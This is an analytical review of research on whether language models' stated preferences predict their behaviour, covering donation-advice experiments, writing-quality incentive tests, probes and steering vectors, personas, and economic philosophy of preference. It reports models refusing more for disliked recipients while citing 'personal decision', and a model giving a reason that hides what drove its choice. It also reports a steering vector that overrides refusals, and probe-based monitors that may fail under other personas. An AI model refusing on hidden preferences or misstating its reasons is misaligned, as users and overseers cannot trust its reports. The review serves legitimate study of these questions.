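In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences predict what it does in separate conversations. They asked five unnamed models to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, and the researchers turned the choices into ratings. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

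The researchers then gave the models other tasks involving the same recipients, without telling them to act on their preferences.

| Task | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advise a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refuse to advise on a donation | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
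| Answer reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models slightly more accurate for preferred recipients, one less accurate, two with no clear effect |
| Complete agent tasks to win money for a recipient | No significant effect |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and both used the same pairs. Answers to the two questions correlate even more strongly than the two methods of measuring preferences do, so the shared format may have contributed. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues point out may have given the models permission to use their own preferences.

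The refusals are better evidence, because refusing is a different kind of behaviour from ranking. When a model disliked both recipients, it refused more often than the sum of their separate effects would predict. The reasons given for refusing also varied, with three of the models saying that the choice was a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients, and in 96% to 99% of those involving the most-preferred quarter. A user couldn't see this pattern from a single refusal.

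### Preferences and the quality of the work

The reading test had 9,427 questions, and the prompt said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named recipient. In the model with the strongest effect, the rank correlation between accuracy and preference was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most-preferred. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much, and with thousands of questions per recipient even a tiny rise can be consistent.

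An effect of that size would not have shown up in the agent tasks. Each model attempted 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, five times for each of its five favourite and five least favourite recipients. If a model solved half the tasks and the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points for the general tasks and 3.5 for the cybersecurity tasks. Slama and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the null result.

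Zhou and Ackerman used a more sensitive test. They had models write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high and the other offered an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the outcomes offered.

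| Difference between the two prompts | How often the expected entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% |

The confidence interval for the prizes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The plea to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to do better and the judges could recognize better work. The models also took the prize's description into account in some cases, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause.

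This is good evidence that the utilities don't act as incentives, at least for short writing tasks. The original choices may still reflect preferences. A translator who prefers one charity to another may translate equally well for both, and developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training could explain their own small effects, but also that the rankings could be shallow associations from the training data. Testing a model with weaker helpfulness training could help distinguish these explanations, because it should show larger effects only if the training was keeping its preferences from affecting its work.

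The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would pay, just as they may have doubted the threats of deletion in the points games. A further experiment could measure effort by whether the model chooses to submit its first draft or do another round of revision, instead of by the quality of the text.

Models' answers to questionnaires can also differ from their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares separate preference questions with choices in three social dilemmas. In the control condition, the models' answers suggested more concern for others and for the environment than they showed in the games, where they favoured their own payoff. Estimates of preferences and decision errors from one game did carry over to another, and generally predicted choices at least as well as assuming that a model carries out its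 persona's priorities almost perfectly. Watching an agent bargain in another game is probably a better guide to how it will bargain than asking which outcomes it prefers.

### What models say they follow

Another way to test a preference is to compare it with the principles a model endorses. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 questions about general principles and paired each one with concrete scenarios. They asked each model ten paraphrases of each general question to measure how often it endorsed the principle, then measured how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. The average absolute difference between the two rates was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

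Some of that difference could be chance. If a model favoured a principle half the time in both formats, ten independent answers in each would still give an average difference of about 0.18. Whether an answer contradicts a principle also depends on how the researchers match answers to principles. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. As the controller of a self-driving car, it swerved into one person to save five pedestrians, but it would not swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count that refusal as a deviation from utilitarianism. But a chooser would give all three answers if it considered killing someone between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as letting someone die, a ratio that the scenarios reveal and the general question didn't cover.

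They also measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities:

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a deeper change in GPT's internal reasoning. The measure can't show that, because they calculated it from the answers alone. It also grows faster when the stated answer was nearly unanimous. A rise from 50% to 90% gives 0.37, while an equally large fall from 95% to 55% gives 0.69. Four of the 23 questions account for more than half of GPT-4.1's total.

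Their most useful example concerns dating. When GPT-4.1 played a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive of two partners, but when it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the richer one. When asked why, it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender, the only thing that had changed. Models' self-reported costs similarly failed to match their diagnoses. But the general question in the dating example was whether *people* put looks before money, so the model's answer was a belief about people, not a principle it claimed to follow.

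### Looking for a preference inside the network

As a network processes text, every layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a regression that predicts some quantity from them. Gilg and colleagues trained probes to predict how much a model likes a task. They collected choices between pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and then looked for weights w and a constant b such that

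predicted utility = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations at the token that ends the user's message. They call w the *preference vector*.

On tasks that the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. A probe could do this just by recognizing topics, if the model liked fiction and disliked requests for weapons. The researchers therefore trained it on 13 topics and tested it on the fourteenth, which lowered the correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on a separate model that turns text into numbers but doesn't choose tasks. That probe did worse in both tests, so the choosing model's activations contain information about its preferences beyond the content of the tasks.

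When an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite changed the model's preferences, the probe's predictions also changed. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95 on tasks about the subject, and at 0.86 when the subject appeared in another kind of task, such as a maths problem about cheese.

To test whether the model uses this information to choose, the researchers added the preference vector to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called *steering*. In Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 at one extreme to about 0.99 at the other, with changes no larger than 6% of the activations' average size. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers picked the layer after a trial on 50 pairs and the range of steering strengths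 after seeing the results, but neither choice could produce a swing that large. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project, reported a weak steering effect.

Steering shows that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but not what the vector represents. The same vector overrides refusals of harmful requests and makes the model less likely to raise ethical concerns. It also gives true statements higher scores than false ones. A general signal for "go ahead" or "this is right" could have all of these effects. Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have found the only such vector, because several unrelated ones predict the choices about as well. Their methods produced no comparable shift in choices in Qwen, the larger model, so the evidence so far shows that Qwen contains information that predicts its choices, but not that it uses this information.

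The study also measures the appeal of whole tasks, not the weight of a single attribute. To look for a price weight, a researcher could train a probe on flights, raise one fare in steps of $30, and check whether the probe's predicted utility falls by the amount the fitted weight implies. Steering should then change the model's choice the way a lower fare would.

### The same vector under another persona

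The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the utilities of Gemma's "evil" character. If the probe had only learned what the default assistant likes, it should have done no better than the assistant's own utilities, whose correlation with the evil character's was −0.146. The probe did clearly better, but its correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

A more direct test used 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless version on the same topic, and a response that carried out the request. The probe scored the harmful versions lower by an average of 4.52 with no persona, but higher by 1.15 with the evil persona. The probe trained on the separate text model scored the harmful versions lower in both cases. Under the evil persona, the model therefore seems to use some of the same machinery to mark tasks as good, but applies it to different tasks.

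Steering worked under all six personas tested. The vector found in the default assistant raised the average chance of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95. In open-ended conversations, the vector appeared to make the evil character more evil, but it had no such effect on the default assistant.

The representation is only partly shared across personas. When the researchers compared Qwen's default assistant with a version that further training had made sadistic, a probe trained on either one was useless for the other. Gilg and colleagues had described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in a conference abstract, but their revised paper says only that some preference information transfers. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also reports that models encode traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas. A monitoring tool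 built on the default assistant may therefore fail when the model adopts another persona, which is when a developer might most want it to work.

### Patterns of choice or states of mind

Whether any of this amounts to a preference depends partly on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers have debated since Samuelson, mostly with people in mind.

On the behavioural reading, a preference is a pattern in choices. Saying that a traveller prefers the fast flight means only that the traveller would pick it over the slow one. On the mental reading, a preference is a state of the chooser that helps to produce the choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds a version of this view, in which a preference is an overall comparison of the options from the chooser's point of view, based on everything the chooser considers relevant.

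Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two main arguments against the behavioural reading. The first is that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado doesn't prefer wasabi, and an economist who concluded that they did would predict their later choices badly. The diagnosis studies ran into the same problem. The second argument is that if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice, because nothing causes itself.

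Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the argument from belief. Economists need to know what the chooser takes the options to be, so they should describe the person with the spoon as choosing "what looks like avocado". Thoma argues that once economists have described the options correctly, they can still treat preferences as patterns in choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies to the argument about causes that explanations don't have to be causal. A theory can also explain by bringing many facts under a few assumptions, as when two weights account for hundreds of choices between flights.

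Beck finds these defences unconvincing and points to a third option, *functionalism*, which identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. A functionalist can ignore how brains work, as a behaviourist can, but still treat preferences as causes. Experiments on language models can address this version of the mental reading most directly, because researchers can change a network's activations and see what happens to its choices.

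### Choices that depend on motives and menus

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Amartya Sen argued that people may follow a moral rule that makes them act as if they had preferences they don't have. For example, two prisoners may each refuse to betray the other because of such a rule, even though both want the shorter sentence that betrayal would bring. Their choices wouldn't reveal that preference.

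Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further, arguing that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose a dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which looks like a contradiction unless we know that the guest thinks it rude to take the last one.

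Thoma's approach can handle the guest by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But a researcher who redescribes the options after seeing the answers can make any choices look consistent. The researcher therefore has to describe the options before seeing the answers, and the description has to predict something new, such as that the guest will also leave the last pear.

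Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that preferences can depend on who is choosing, and that people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. A forced choice between "A" and "B" always puts a language model in this second situation.

### One model with two sets of weights

Suppose a flight-booking model with no persona makes choices that imply an hour saved is worth $50, however the options are worded. When prompted to play a travel agent who wants to ruin holidays, it reliably picks slower flights over faster ones and expensive flights over cheap ones. The weights on time and price have both changed sign but not size, so their ratio is still $50 an hour. A researcher who reported only that ratio would miss the reversal.

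On the behavioural reading, the two sets of weights don't contradict each other. The model has one stable pattern under each prompt, and a table that lists both describes everything its choices reveal. Thoma's approach would include the role in the description of the option, so that "booking the slow flight as a saboteur" and "booking it as an assistant" are different things to choose. There is then no question of which set of weights is the model's real one. The table is enough for a company that will use one fixed prompt, but it doesn't predict what the model would choose under a third persona.

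Sen's argument implies that the reversal alone doesn't make the model inconsistent. A chooser who wants to play each role well would book good flights in one and bad flights in the other for the same reason. In that case, the flight choices reflect the role, and neither set of weights shows what, if anything, the model would want without a role.

For Hausman, the same choices have two possible explanations. The persona may have changed how the model evaluates flights, or the model may evaluate them as before but prefer to do what the user asks, and now believe the user is asking for bad flights. To separate these explanations, the researcher could ask the model which flight would suit the traveller best. If the saboteur names the fast, cheap flight and then books the other, it isn't mistaken about which flight is good. But it could still be choosing the bad flight only because it believes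 the user wants it to play a saboteur.

A functionalist would look at what happens inside the network. The results for Gemma suggest that a persona can change which tasks the network marks as favourable, and that these marks influence its choices. Gilg and colleagues also report that steering with the vector can make the model pick a task that goes against its persona's instructions, which is hard to explain if the vector only tracks obedience. These results support saying that a persona has preferences in the functional sense. They give little support to the idea of one hidden chooser behind all the personas, and the researchers found no clear sign of one.

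The behavioural reading is enough to predict and control what a model does, with the steering evidence added when someone wants a causal explanation. A claim that frustrating a preference harms the model needs a further argument about which states matter morally, and more precise estimates of the weights can't supply it. Some theories of consciousness require representations of good and bad for pleasure or suffering, but none of the theories Gilg and colleagues cite treats such representations as sufficient. Gilg and colleagues suggest that if being a subject of welfare requires broadly consistent preferences, then personas are better candidates than whole models, but they say that their experiments don't test for consciousness or welfare.

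### Telling an unstable weight from a response to instructions

A weight may change with the prompt because it is unstable, as when adding blank lines doubles the value a model places on an hour. It may also change because the model is doing what it was asked to do, as when the hotel model responded to relevant information by choosing the cheapest room for a student on a budget.

An experiment can separate the two by varying the instruction and the wording independently. The user states how much an hour is worth ($20, $100 or no figure), and the researcher writes each version in ten ways that mean the same. Two invented models could give these estimates:

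| Value of an hour that the user states | Model A, average and range | Model B, average and range |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 ($46 to $55) | $50 ($25 to $90) |
| $20 | $22 ($18 to $26) | $43 ($20 to $80) |
| $100 | $95 ($85 to $106) | $58 ($30 to $100) |

When the instructed value changes by $80, model A's average moves by $73 and model B's by $15. Dividing by 80 gives slopes of 0.91 and 0.19, where 1 would mean that the model fully adopts what the user says. The ranges measure instability. Model A's weights depend heavily on the instructed value, as they should, while model B's depend only slightly on that value and strongly on how the instruction is worded. A researcher who tested only one wording per instruction could easily confuse the two models.

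Three controls make the comparison stricter. Irrelevant facts, such as the traveller's name, shouldn't change the estimate. An instruction about time shouldn't change how the model trades a refundable ticket against money. The estimate should return to its original value in a new conversation without the instruction. Shifts during a long conversation need a separate check, because *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models can drift away from their default persona without anyone asking them to. The researcher can measure the weights at the start, let the model talk about unrelated subjects, and measure the weights again in copies of the conversation. Any change would count as instability, since nobody gave the model a reason to value time differently.

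Advice offers a practical version of the test. In the summary on the UK AI Security Institute's website, Slama and colleagues describe simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, and report that the models' advice was in line with the models' own preferences. Comparing the two groups of users helps separate a model's preferences from its users' priorities. If a model follows its users completely, its advice to those who disagree with it should resemble its own ranking only as much as their rankings do. Any additional resemblance comes from the model's own preferences.

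A response can be stable and follow the instruction closely and still be wrong. The model playing the saboteur, which books slow, expensive flights under every wording, passes the test as well as model A does. Whether it should have accepted the role depends on who gave the instruction and who is harmed by the bookings, and the researcher has to settle that before calling the reversal a success or a failure.
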